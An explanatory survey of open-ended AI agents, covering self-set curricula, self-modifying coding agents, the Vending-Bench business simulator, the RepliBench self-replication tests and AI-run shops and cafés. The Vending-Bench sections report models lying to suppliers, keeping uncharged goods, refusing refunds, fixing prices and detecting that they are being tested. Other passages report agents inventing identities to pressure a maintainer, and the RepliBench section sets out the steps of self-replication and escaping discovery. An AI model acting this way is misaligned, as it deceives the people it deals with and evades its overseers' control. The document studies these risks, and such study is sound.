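Minecraft is a video game in which players gather materials and make tools, with no set ending. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to play it without training the model further. They wrote one overarching goal into the prompt, to discover "as many diverse things as possible", and let the system choose its own tasks.

Voyager's automatic curriculum is a call to GPT-4 that includes the player's belongings, surroundings and health, along with the tasks it has completed and failed. GPT-4 replies with a next task, which should not be too hard. In a desert, this might be collecting sand and cactus before looking for iron. A second call writes a program to carry out the task, and the game returns errors or messages, such as a note that the player needs seven more iron ingots. A third call acts as a critic, judging whether the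 task is complete and suggesting corrections. After four failed rounds, Voyager requests a different task from the curriculum and may return to the failed one later. When the critic judges a task complete, Voyager stores the program in a skill library under a description of what it does. For each new task, Voyager retrieves the five most relevant programs and can build on them.

Within 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other agents tested. It made iron tools in all three runs and diamond tools in one. AutoGPT, another agent that broke goals into subgoals, made iron tools more slowly and never made diamond tools. When the researchers put Voyager into a new world with its skill library but no belongings, it completed all four unfamiliar tasks, including making a compass, in every run.

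Replacing the automatic curriculum with a random one cut the number of items by 93%, mainly because many tasks are impossible before others are done. A curriculum designed by hand also did worse, since it didn't account for the player's situation. Removing the critic cut the number of items by 73%.

The goal left the system less freedom than its wording suggests. *VoyagerVision* (2025), which extends the system, notes that the curriculum prompt focuses on collecting resources from wood to diamond, which is the game's own order of progression. GPT-4's training data also included a great deal about Minecraft. Even so, the model sometimes proposed making a copper sword, which does not exist in the game.

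### Asking a model what is interesting

A learner that follows only learning progress can spend forever on trivial variations. After it learns to stack three blocks on the left side of a table, it can make real progress at stacking them slightly further to the right, and then further still. *OMNI* (2023) addresses this by using a language model to judge which of the learnable tasks are interesting. The rationale is that the model has learned from its training text what humans find interesting, which researchers had been unable to write down as a formula.

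*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) removes the fixed list of tasks. A language model reads an archive of tasks that the learner has completed or failed and describes a new one. Another step turns the description into code for a simulated world, including the functions needed to train a learner in it. A second check of whether the task is interesting then compares it with the most similar ones in the archive, and the learner trains only on tasks that pass. A task generator that can write code is far less restricted than one limited to POET's five terrain features.

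Hughes and colleagues call a judge of this kind a proxy observer, because it is part of the system and stands in for the people outside it. Its judgments of what is interesting then limit what the system will explore. Judging what is interesting is also easier in a simulated playground than in research, where most models did little better than chance on the TASTE benchmark.

### Practice on self-written puzzles

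AlphaZero became superhuman by playing against itself, which works because the rules of a game determine who has won. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to reasoning. A single language model acts as both a proposer that writes puzzles and a solver that attempts them, and reinforcement learning improves it in both roles. The researchers supplied only one trivial starting program, which returns its input, and no puzzles or answers.

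Every puzzle consists of a program, an input and an output. For example, a program might double each number in a list and add up the results, so the input [1, 2, 3] gives the output 12. The solver may have to predict the output from the program and the input, find an input that gives 12 (the list [6] would also work), or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs. Python runs each proposed program to obtain the true output, and the system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different results on two runs. Python then checks the solver's answer, which makes the reward verifiable.

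The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. The solver tries each puzzle several times, and if p is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward is:

reward = 0 if p = 0 or p = 1, and 1 − p otherwise

If the solver succeeds in 2 of 8 attempts, p is 0.25 and the proposer earns 0.75. The table's last column gives the variance of the results, p(1 − p), a common measure of how much a solver can learn by comparing its successes with its failures.

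| Attempts solved, out of 8 | Proposer's reward | Variance of the results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.109 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.109 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues write that the reward is highest for tasks of moderate difficulty, but their formula gives the highest reward to a puzzle that the solver solves only once in eight attempts. In practice, the small number of attempts shifts the preference back towards moderate difficulty. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability q, the average reward over eight attempts is (1 − q) − (1 − q)⁸, which peaks at about 0.65 when q is 26%. A puzzle with a 5% chance of success gets an average reward of only 0.29, because the solver usually fails all eight times and the proposer then gets nothing. With 64 attempts the peak would move down to about 6%, so measuring the success rate more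 accurately would push the proposer towards much harder puzzles.

The training raised scores on ordinary tests. A 7-billion-parameter coding version of the open model Qwen2.5 rose from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding benchmarks and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics, although it had practised only on its own programming puzzles. Its overall average of 50.4 was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems. Larger models gained more, with the overall average rising by 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

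But little of this improvement came from learning to choose puzzles. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and left the proposer as it was, the average score of the 7-billion-parameter general model fell from 46.8 to 45.4. Removing the earlier puzzles from the proposer's prompt, where they served as examples to differ from, lowered the average more, to 43.8. An endless supply of varied, checkable puzzles seems to have mattered more than skill at choosing them.

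### Self-play in 2026

Later work has kept the two roles and changed the reward or the kind of task. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes 1 − p as a common reward for difficulty and replaces it with one based on how training on a task changes the solver. For agents that search the web, *SearchMaster* (2026) notes that a question with a low success rate may be hard for reasons unrelated to searching, so its system also rewards the evidence behind a question and the use of tools.

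*Explorer-Zero* (2026) extends self-play to longer tasks in an interactive environment. Its proposer explores the environment and builds a task from a sequence of subtasks. The solver attempts the task eight times, and its success rate determines the proposer's reward. The solver then trains on new attempts, with rewards for individual subtasks, so it can still learn from a long attempt that fails near the end. As the solver improves, old tasks become easy and the proposer has to string together longer sequences. The system discards tasks whose completion it cannot verify and gives the proposer no reward for them.

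Two systems from 2026 are designed to work without such verification. In *SCOPE* (2026), a challenger writes open-ended tasks based on documents, and a solver looks up material and answers them. A judge, a frozen copy of the model both started from, writes a scoring guide for each task and grades the answers. The solver trains only on tasks where its average grade is between 0.2 and 0.8, and the challenger's reward is highest for tasks near the middle of the scale, not for the hardest ones. *Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes Better Deep Researcher* (2026) also trains the judge, on the argument that earlier self-play was limited to verifiable tasks while much real work has unclear boundaries.

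Both designs bring the method closer to open-ended work, but they also make it depend on a model's judgement, which carries two risks that checking answers with Python avoids. A frozen judge may fail to recognise answers better than it could write itself, and a judge that learns together with the solver could drift towards whatever the solver produces.

Better tasks also don't prove that the system has become better at setting them. The review *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) makes this point about systems that generate their own training material, where harder tasks can improve the learner without any change in the generator.

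### Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent can also try to improve its own design. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible to find in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

The system starts with one coding agent, made of a language model and a simple scaffold with two tools. The agent can change the scaffold's code but not the model. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. The parent reads the records of its own benchmark runs, proposes a feature that might help and writes it into a copy of its code. The system then tests the new agent on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well. The new agent joins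 the archive as long as it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of changes to real software, up from 20%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, the best agent's score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the rewriting in both experiments, so the scores are far below what current agents reach. The gains, however, came from the scaffold alone. The agents had given themselves finer tools for viewing and editing files, and had learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. These changes also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead, the first agent scored 19% on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5%.

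The system did worse without its archive. A version that always built on its latest agent could not return to a better starting point after a bad change. In the SWE-bench experiment, agents in the best agent's lineage scored below their parents at rounds 4 and 56 before the lineage recovered.

Several successors change how the search works. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by the promise of its whole line of descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent alters its own tools while working on a task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) gives the agent more evidence before each change. The original typically looks at one failed run on one task. The Mendel version can compare an agent's runs on several tasks, or two agents' runs on the same task, which helps the agent find faults in its general way of working.

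*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents the most thorough successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine. In the earlier system, a procedure written by people turned past results into an instruction on what to improve. The agent could not change this procedure, which was written for programming tasks. A hyperagent combines the part that solves tasks and the part that plans improvements in one program, and the agent can edit all of it.

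| Test | First agent | After self-modification | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (all of Polyglot) | 8.4% | 26.7% | 30.7% for the original Darwin Gödel Machine |
| Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | 0% | 71% | 63% for an existing reviewing agent |
| Writing a reward function for a simulated four-legged robot | 0.060 | 0.372 | 0.348 for the standard reward function |

The results are medians of five runs. The first agent scored zero on paper review because it failed to give its answers in the required format, which exaggerates the gain. The original Darwin Gödel Machine had a median of zero on both of the new tests. When researchers adapted it to them by hand, it reached 59% and 0.348. The hyperagent's lead over that version was not statistically significant, but the hyperagent did the adapting itself.

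The hyperagent also wrote tools to manage its work, including a record of past scores and a memory for plans. In one stored note, it wrote that the 55th version judged papers too harshly, that the 64th was better balanced, and that the next step was to combine the two. It later noted that the 66th version accepted 94% of papers and that accuracy had fallen to 52%. It attributed this to an over-correction and set a target of 62–64% accuracy with 55–65% of papers rejected. The Village's agents seldom corrected course like this, but the hyperagent had the advantage of a score after every change.

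Some of this skill carried over to a new field. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took the improvement-planning part from agents that had worked on papers and robots, froze it, and gave it 50 rounds to produce a grader for olympiad mathematics. Accuracy on the test problems rose from zero to 62%, whereas the untrained planner made no progress. But when agents had 200 rounds and could keep changing themselves, one that started from scratch reached 61% and one with the transferred skills reached 64%, so the transferred skills mainly made improvement faster. When the system started from a good existing grader, accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%, a modest gain that better indicates what self-modification adds to an agent that already works.

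### Who supplies the objective, the space and the check

In each system, people chose what counts as improvement and drew the boundary around what the system could invent.

| System | Objective set by people | What the system can invent | What decides success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal exploration | Make learning progress | Goals within a space the researchers define | Their measure of competence |
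| POET | New courses, neither too easy nor too hard | Terrain with five adjustable features | The simulator's score |
| Voyager | Discover diverse things | Anything its programs can do in Minecraft | A GPT-4 critic |
| OMNI-EPIC | Learnable and interesting tasks | Worlds that a model can write as code for a simulator | Results in the simulator, and a model's view of what is interesting |
| Absolute Zero | Puzzles the solver sometimes fails | Python programs that always give the same result | Python |
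| Explorer-Zero | Tasks of suitable difficulty | Sequences of subtasks in a given environment | Automatic checks of each subtask |
| SCOPE | Document tasks of medium difficulty | Questions about a supplied set of documents | A frozen copy of the starting model |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A higher coding score | Changes to its own scaffold | The benchmark's tests |
| Hyperagents | Higher scores on chosen tests | Changes to its scaffold and its way of improving | Tests, human decisions or a simulator |

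Both papers on self-modifying agents list these fixed parts as limitations. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues list the fixed set of tasks first, and suggest letting the system generate new tasks as its abilities grow. They did not let the agent change its evaluation, partly for safety. An agent that could rewrite its own test could raise its score without improving, and the agents in the July incident put great effort into a similar shortcut.

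One can still argue that these systems have the ability that bounded tests leave out. People also choose goals within limits they didn't set, as a shopkeeper does in a market. An owner who asks an agent to grow a business supplies a broad aim and a world to act in, much as Voyager's designers did. Voyager then chose tasks that suited its situation, gave up on those that kept failing and reused what it had learned. It found 93% fewer items without that choice of tasks, so its choices contributed to its results. Systems that can write programs, such as Absolute Zero and OMNI-EPIC, choose from a space so large that its human origin hardly restricts them.

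The opposing argument is that these systems mostly choose tasks by difficulty, while open-ended work requires choosing them by value. Absolute Zero's proposer never has to judge whether a puzzle is useful, because nobody needs the answers and a pointless puzzle trains the solver just as well. Even its choice of difficulty added only 1.4 points. An agent raising money for charity faces many tasks of suitable difficulty that bring in nothing, and the Village's agents found many of them. These systems can also try again after a failure, whereas a business can't open its shop repeatedly to find out how often its plan works. POET considers up to 512 new courses at a time, Absolute Zero's solver tries each puzzle repeatedly, and the Darwin Gödel Machine can go back to an earlier version after a bad change.

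The second argument seems stronger for the goals that matter most in open-ended work. The experiments show that language models can put tasks in a sensible order and revise a failing plan when they get a frequent and reliable score. They provide much less evidence that models can choose a goal when the score arrives late or nobody has defined one. OMNI's judgments of interest come closest to measuring worth, but a task that a model judges interesting may be worth nothing to the person paying for it.

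None of these systems had to pay for anything. A single run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks and incurred significant language model charges, which the researchers paid.

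## Acquiring resources in simulations and controlled tests

An agent left to pursue a broad goal for months might have to pay its own running costs, and it would need other resources besides money to keep going.

### Four kinds of resource

An agent needs money to buy goods and services, and it has to keep enough to pay bills when they are due. Computing power is also what the agent runs on, so the agent stops when nobody pays for it. Accounts and identity include email addresses, bank accounts and logins with cloud providers. Banks and many other firms run know-your-customer checks to verify that a customer is a real person or company. For human labour, the agent has to persuade or pay someone to do what it cannot do through a computer, such as filling a shelf or signing a lease.

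Each resource makes the others easier to get. Opening a bank account requires an identity, receiving money usually requires an account, and both computing power and labour cost money. An agent that starts with none of them therefore has a much harder task than one that starts with $500 in a bank account. Agents sometimes try to acquire these resources without being asked. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, describes agents in a British government test that created fake online identities to pressure the maintainer of a software project.

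Ordinary task suites supply these resources in advance. There is some reason for this, since a task that required a real bank account would measure the bank's decisions as well as the agent's skill. But the agent then never has to decide whether something is worth its price or whether it can still afford the next step. Simulated businesses require the agent to make those decisions without risking anyone's money.

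### A year with one vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in simulated and real businesses, released a vending machine simulator in February 2025 and a harder version later that year. In the current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent manages one machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It starts with $500, an email address and a storage space. It is instructed to maximise profit and is scored only on its final bank balance, so unsold stock is worth nothing.

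The agent pays $2 a day for the location, or $730 over a year, and the run ends early if it misses more than ten daily payments in a row. The simulation also charges the agent every week for the tokens it writes. An agent that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days at most.

To sell anything, the agent has to work through several steps:

1. It searches the internet for wholesalers and writes to them by email.
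2. It reads the simulated replies, which arrive overnight, and bargains. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or change the offer once they have the agent's interest, and even honest ones try to get as much as they can.
3. It places an order and waits for the goods to reach its storage space. Deliveries can be late, and a trusted supplier can go out of business.
4. It moves the goods into the machine and sets prices.
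5. It collects the cash from the machine. Card payments reach the bank account without any action on its part.

Unhappy customers may also demand refunds at any time. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the model writes 60 to 100 million tokens on average. No context window holds that much, so the agent also has tools for taking notes and setting reminders.

The customers are a formula. Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, the paper on the first version, had the language model GPT-4o generate three numbers for each product: its base sales, a reference price, and an elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. Written out in the simplest way, daily sales are:

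sales = base sales × (1 + elasticity × (price − reference price) / reference price)

The simulator then adjusts the result for the day of the week, the month, the weather and the variety of goods on offer, and adds random noise.

Suppose a canned drink has base sales of 10 a day, a reference price of $2 and an elasticity of −1.5. If the agent charges $2.40, which is 20% above the reference price, sales fall by 30% to 7. With a wholesale price of $1.20, daily profit rises only from $8 to $8.40. If the agent instead keeps the price at $2 and bargains the supplier down to $0.80, daily profit rises to $12.

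This fits what Andon Labs observed in the second version, where the best models get good prices by negotiating persistently or looking for better suppliers.

### Scores in 2026

The table gives the average final balance for selected models, over five or six runs each. A dash marks a result reported without a margin.

| Model | Average final balance | Margin | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | – | November 2026 |
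| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 | September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | – | September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 | September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 | September 2026 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | – | September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | – | November 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 | September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | – | September 2026 |
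| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | ± $1,367 | September 2026 |

The November figures come from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The figures for GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), and the rest come from the company's leaderboard.

The leaderboard does not label its margins as standard deviations or standard errors, and the distinction matters with so few runs. GPT-6 Astra finished $4,333 ahead of Claude Opus 5. If the margins are standard errors, that lead is about 1.8 times the standard error of the difference, so luck could explain it. If they are standard deviations across five runs, the lead is about 4.1 times the standard error of the difference, and luck is a very unlikely explanation. In either case, the results do not justify ranking Opus 5 above Opus 4.7, and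 Gemini 4 Carbon's $970 lead over Astra is smaller than Astra's margin.

Scores have risen quickly since the models of late 2025. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $3,591 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, so the record roughly tripled in about a year. Andon Labs fits a straight line through the successive records, which rises by $822 a month.

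The *Vending-Bench 2* page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the year. Gemini 4 Carbon made about a quarter of that. The estimate is a calculation of what a good strategy would earn, though Epoch AI treats it as skilled human performance, and a person who actually played the year might do worse. If the linear trend held, models would need more than four and a half years to reach $63,000.

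The agents pay a simulated weekly charge for tokens, but not the real bill for running them. According to Andon Labs, a simulated year costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting those fees would shrink Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381. If the customers were real, both would still make far more than they cost to run.

*AutoVend* (2026) points out that a final balance also shows little about why an agent did well or badly. AutoVend spreads the vending business over several sites and scores parts of the operation separately. Other recent simulators cover online shops and a supermarket, and some trace gains and losses to particular actions.

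### The early collapses

In the first Vending-Bench, many agents failed to keep the business running. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218, but in its worst run it sold nothing. The one person who tried the task, for five hours and without preparation, reached $844. Net worth included unsold stock, so these scores are not comparable with the bank balances in version 2. Only one of Sonnet's five runs ended with more cash than the $500 it started with.

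Most collapses began with the same small mistake. The agent read a delivery date in a supplier's email and assumed on the morning of that day that the goods had already arrived, although they might come later in the day. It gave the order to restock the machine, got an error, and looked for a serious problem to explain it, when waiting a few hours would have been enough.

In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared that the business had failed and was closed. When the $2 daily fee kept being charged, it reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime, and it replied to further prompts that the business no longer existed. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and threatened legal action with ever shorter deadlines, down to one second. One o3-mini run ended with the model describing its actions in words instead of calling the tools, and doing nothing useful for about 1,300 messages.

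Backlund and Petersson checked whether sales stopped because the models' memory had filled up. Across nine models, the correlation between the average day sales stopped and the average day the 30,000-token memory filled up was only 0.17. On average, Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory was full, while Haiku stopped 24 days before. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one. Removing the daily fee didn't help that model either, and with no fee to pay, it tended to let the days pass.

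The leading models no longer break down like this. Andon Labs reports that they use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year, whereas in 2025 every model's activity dropped over time. Better models are probably the main reason, but the second version of the test also has better tools for notes and reminders and a clearer statement of the scoring rule, so these changes may explain some of the improvement. Not every model is this steady. Grok 4.3, for example, finished with an average of $35.

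### What the simulator leaves out

Vending-Bench 2 tests whether an agent can turn a little money into more, but it gives the agent nearly everything else a new business has to obtain. The agent has an employer, a name, an address and a working bank account from the first day, and never has to prove who it is. It also gets free labour, because it can move goods from storage to the machine by calling a tool. A real operator would have to find somebody to do this, pay them, and replace them when they left.

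Simulated demand is also artificial. A formula based on price, weather and season omits other reasons a person may ignore a vending machine, such as dirt or a new café next door, so an agent that has learned the formula has not necessarily learned anything about customers. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where agents start businesses with real money, several of the businesses listed had made a handful of sales and had lost money overall.

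The score also largely leaves out reputational and legal consequences, and some models have profited from that. Claude Opus 5.5 paid one supplier $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had been refused. The competing supplier matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't been charged for, and Grok 4.7 refused most refunds. According to TechRadar, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar and then decided not to pay it. In Vending-Bench Arena, where agents compete, some models have fixed prices together. A real company that behaved like this could lose its suppliers, its ability to take card payments, or a lawsuit, any of which might cost more than it had saved. However, a model can score well without being dishonest. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it earned more than any of the models that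 did.

Some models know they are in a test. Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the Vending-Bench paper, including the three numbers behind each product's sales. It interpreted a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as test questions, which was partly right, since the published description mentions both hazards. 新智元 reports that it nevertheless finished twelfth, having placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks the model's caution only partly explains this result. A model that doubts its customers exist may treat them differently from real ones, which makes its balance harder to interpret as a measure of business skill.

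### RepliBench

An agent that can raise money is useful to its owner but dangerous if it escapes the owner's control, as Backlund and Petersson point out about their own benchmark. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body behind the test in which agents invented identities, has studied this danger with RepliBench, a benchmark published in 2025. RepliBench separately tests the abilities an agent would need to copy itself to other computers and keep running there.

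The tasks fall into four families: obtaining a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), obtaining computing power and the money to pay for it, setting up a working copy of the model on the new machines, and keeping access to those machines over time. Two of the tasks, passing the identity checks required for financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider, are not part of Vending-Bench. AISI keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret.

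AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had success rates above 60%. The strongest models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves and keep their access. All the tasks are simplified versions of real actions, and AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed outside controlled conditions. It had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously.

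These results are more than a year old. No title in AISI's list of blog posts up to late October 2026 mentions newer RepliBench scores. In March 2026 the institute introduced a test of a related ability, SandboxEscapeBench, which checks whether agents can break out of the sealed environments in which testers run them. Last summer it found that agents' measured ability changes when they are allowed more computing power during a test. Given how much models have improved on other tests, the success rates from 2025 probably understate what current models could do on the same tasks.

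### Why separate passes don't add up to a chain

To replicate in the real world, an agent would have to complete the steps in sequence without being discovered. If it had an independent 60% chance of success at each of four steps, its chance of completing all four in a single attempt would be 0.6⁴, or 13%. This figure is only an illustration, because AISI's 60% is an average over tasks and the later stages are harder than the earlier ones.

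The agent's chance of finishing depends heavily on whether it can retry. With three independent attempts at each step, its chance per step rises to 94% and its chance of finishing to 77%. But a failed identity check may lead a bank to close the account or alert somebody. If the agent can retry until it is discovered, and each failure has a 50% chance of being discovered, it gets through a step 75% of the time and through all four 32% of the time. The same success rates on separate tests can therefore mean very different risks, depending on how many retries the agent gets and how likely each failure is to be discovered.

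The arithmetic also assumes that each step starts without problems left over from earlier ones. Testers prepare the starting point when they test a step separately, but an agent working through the whole chain starts each step with the results of its earlier actions. It might buy computing power with an account that the provider later freezes, or lose track of a password it will need the following week. A test of buying computing power would count the first case as a success.

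Every part of the job in the first Vending-Bench was easy, but models that could write an email, place an order and stock a machine still made the business fail because they misread one delivery date. The steady performance of the 2026 models is evidence that agents have become much better at stringing simple steps together, at least where an error costs a few dollars. They can also combine harder steps. In spring 2026, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. But breaking into a network is a different problem from earning the money to rent one, and neither result shows that an agent could get past a bank's identity checks and then keep the account open.

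## Running real businesses with real money

In Vending-Bench, a formula based on price, weather and season determines what simulated customers buy. Since spring 2025, companies have also let agents run businesses with real customers. These trials test whether an agent that already has money, a legal identity and human helpers can earn more than it spends. People opened the bank accounts and signed the leases, so the trials don't show whether an agent could start from nothing.

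### Project Vend

In *Project Vend*, the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. It started with some money and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

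The agent sold to real customers, and Andon Labs employees restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. The employees also played the wholesaler without telling the agent, whose email tool could not reach the outside world.

Claudius did parts of the job well. When someone asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers, and it took up a customer's suggestion to accept pre-orders for unusual items. But it lost money, mostly because it priced badly. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. When tungsten cubes became popular with the staff, it quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of them that it priced below cost. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although nearly all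 its customers worked at Anthropic. After a customer questioned this, it announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Anthropic blamed many of these mistakes on the scaffold, which lacked careful prompts and proper business tools. It also suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests.

The follow-up that December, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Claudius also got a customer database, a web browser, reminders and payment links that let it collect money before ordering. Its inventory now always showed what it had paid for each item. New prompts made it research a product's price and delivery time before answering a request. Two agents joined it, a "CEO" that set sales targets and a designer of company merchandise.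 The business grew to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

It is hard to say how much of this came from the models, because Anthropic changed both the models and the scaffold over the same months. Anthropic considers the compulsory research one of the most effective changes because it led to higher prices and more realistic delivery times. The CEO agent probably contributed little. Discounts fell by about 80% after Anthropic added it, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

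Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says the company had seven machines in the offices of AI and related firms, with more than $14,000 in total sales. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, despite regular intervention by the staff. At least one ran on Sonnet 4, and one deployment had a CEO agent, but a Sonnet 4 agent still sold $50 of store credit for $1. A newer model and a supervising agent were therefore not enough to produce a meaningful profit. The later improvement could have come from Sonnet 4.5, from better tools and compulsory research, or from customers who, as Anthropic notes, had begun to tire of pressing for deals.

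The second phase is the best-documented case of an agent's business making money, but people did much of the work. They delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and rescued Claudius from bad deals with customers. Claudius couldn't pay suppliers itself, so it had to go to a person before every purchase. Anthropic calls this "a great deal of human support" and says the business could not yet reliably make a profit even on its most popular items. Anthropic doesn't say whether the profits would cover the cost of running the models or the staff's time.

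Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, made a stronger claim for the office machine, telling Fortune a year after it opened that "I don't actually think humans can do much better" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He gave no accounts to support this, and his company has an interest in the claim because it now offers others its platform for running businesses. He also said that the agents do better at simpler businesses, and that shops and cafés are harder to run than vending machines.

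### A shop and a café

Andon Labs' founders signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna a company credit card, internet access and $100,000. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Ben's Bites' *Inside Andon Market*. It designed the shop and chose a stock of books, games, tea, art prints and gifts. The agent also advertised jobs and interviewed applicants by phone, as blooloop's *Andon Market* describes. The shop opened in April 2026.

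People kept the legal responsibility and some of the control. Andon Labs formally employs the two full-time workers Luna hired and guarantees their pay. Luna told Sherwood News that a board of advisers at the company helps with certain things. When one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, Luna recommended dismissal, although Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, writes that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, reports that people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

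Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who wrote that the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 by September and that revenue was far below the cost of the agent's tokens. If the balance falls by $8,000 a month, the money will run out in spring 2027, about two years before the lease ends. It is unclear whether the balance reflects rent and wages, so the true loss may be larger.

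The shop's main problem is a lack of customers. Thirteen days after opening, Luna reported growing revenue, deals with local artists and a book club in its post *On Running a Real Business*, but recognised that novelty would bring people in only once. In iter.ca's *I went to the AI-run store in SF*, a visitor that April had already noticed few customers. The SFGate reporter found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon and compared the stock to joke Christmas presents. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he were running the shop himself, alongside an AI with a checklist.

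The Stockholm café opened on 18 April 2026 with a budget of about $21,000 and an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona arranged electricity and internet, got a permit for outdoor seating, opened accounts with wholesalers and hired staff. Human baristas make and serve the coffee and take instructions from Mona over Slack.

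The café had about $5,700 in sales by early May but had spent more than $16,000 of its budget. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026) points out that much of this went on one-time setup costs. The early loss is therefore a poor measure of how well Mona ran the café, and Mona's purchases are a better one. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. Some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late for the baristas to make sandwiches. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs's account that Mona also bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Andon Labs attributes some of the repeat orders to earlier purchases dropping out of the context window.

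The later fall in sales threatens the business more than these wasteful one-time purchases. Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026) reported 50 to 80 customers a day. If the $5,700 came from those two weeks, the café took in about $400 a day, or $5 to $8 per customer. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026) reports that by November the café logged fewer than 10 purchases on most days, and that on many days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in. At $5 to $8 per purchase, fewer than 10 purchases would bring in less than $80 a day, which wouldn't cover one barista's pay in Stockholm, even before rent.

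### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

In all these trials, people had already chosen the line of business. In Make Me a Million-Bench, which Andon Labs published in December 2026, the agents had to come up with their own business ideas, including what to sell, to whom and how. This makes it the closest of the real-money trials to an open-ended task.

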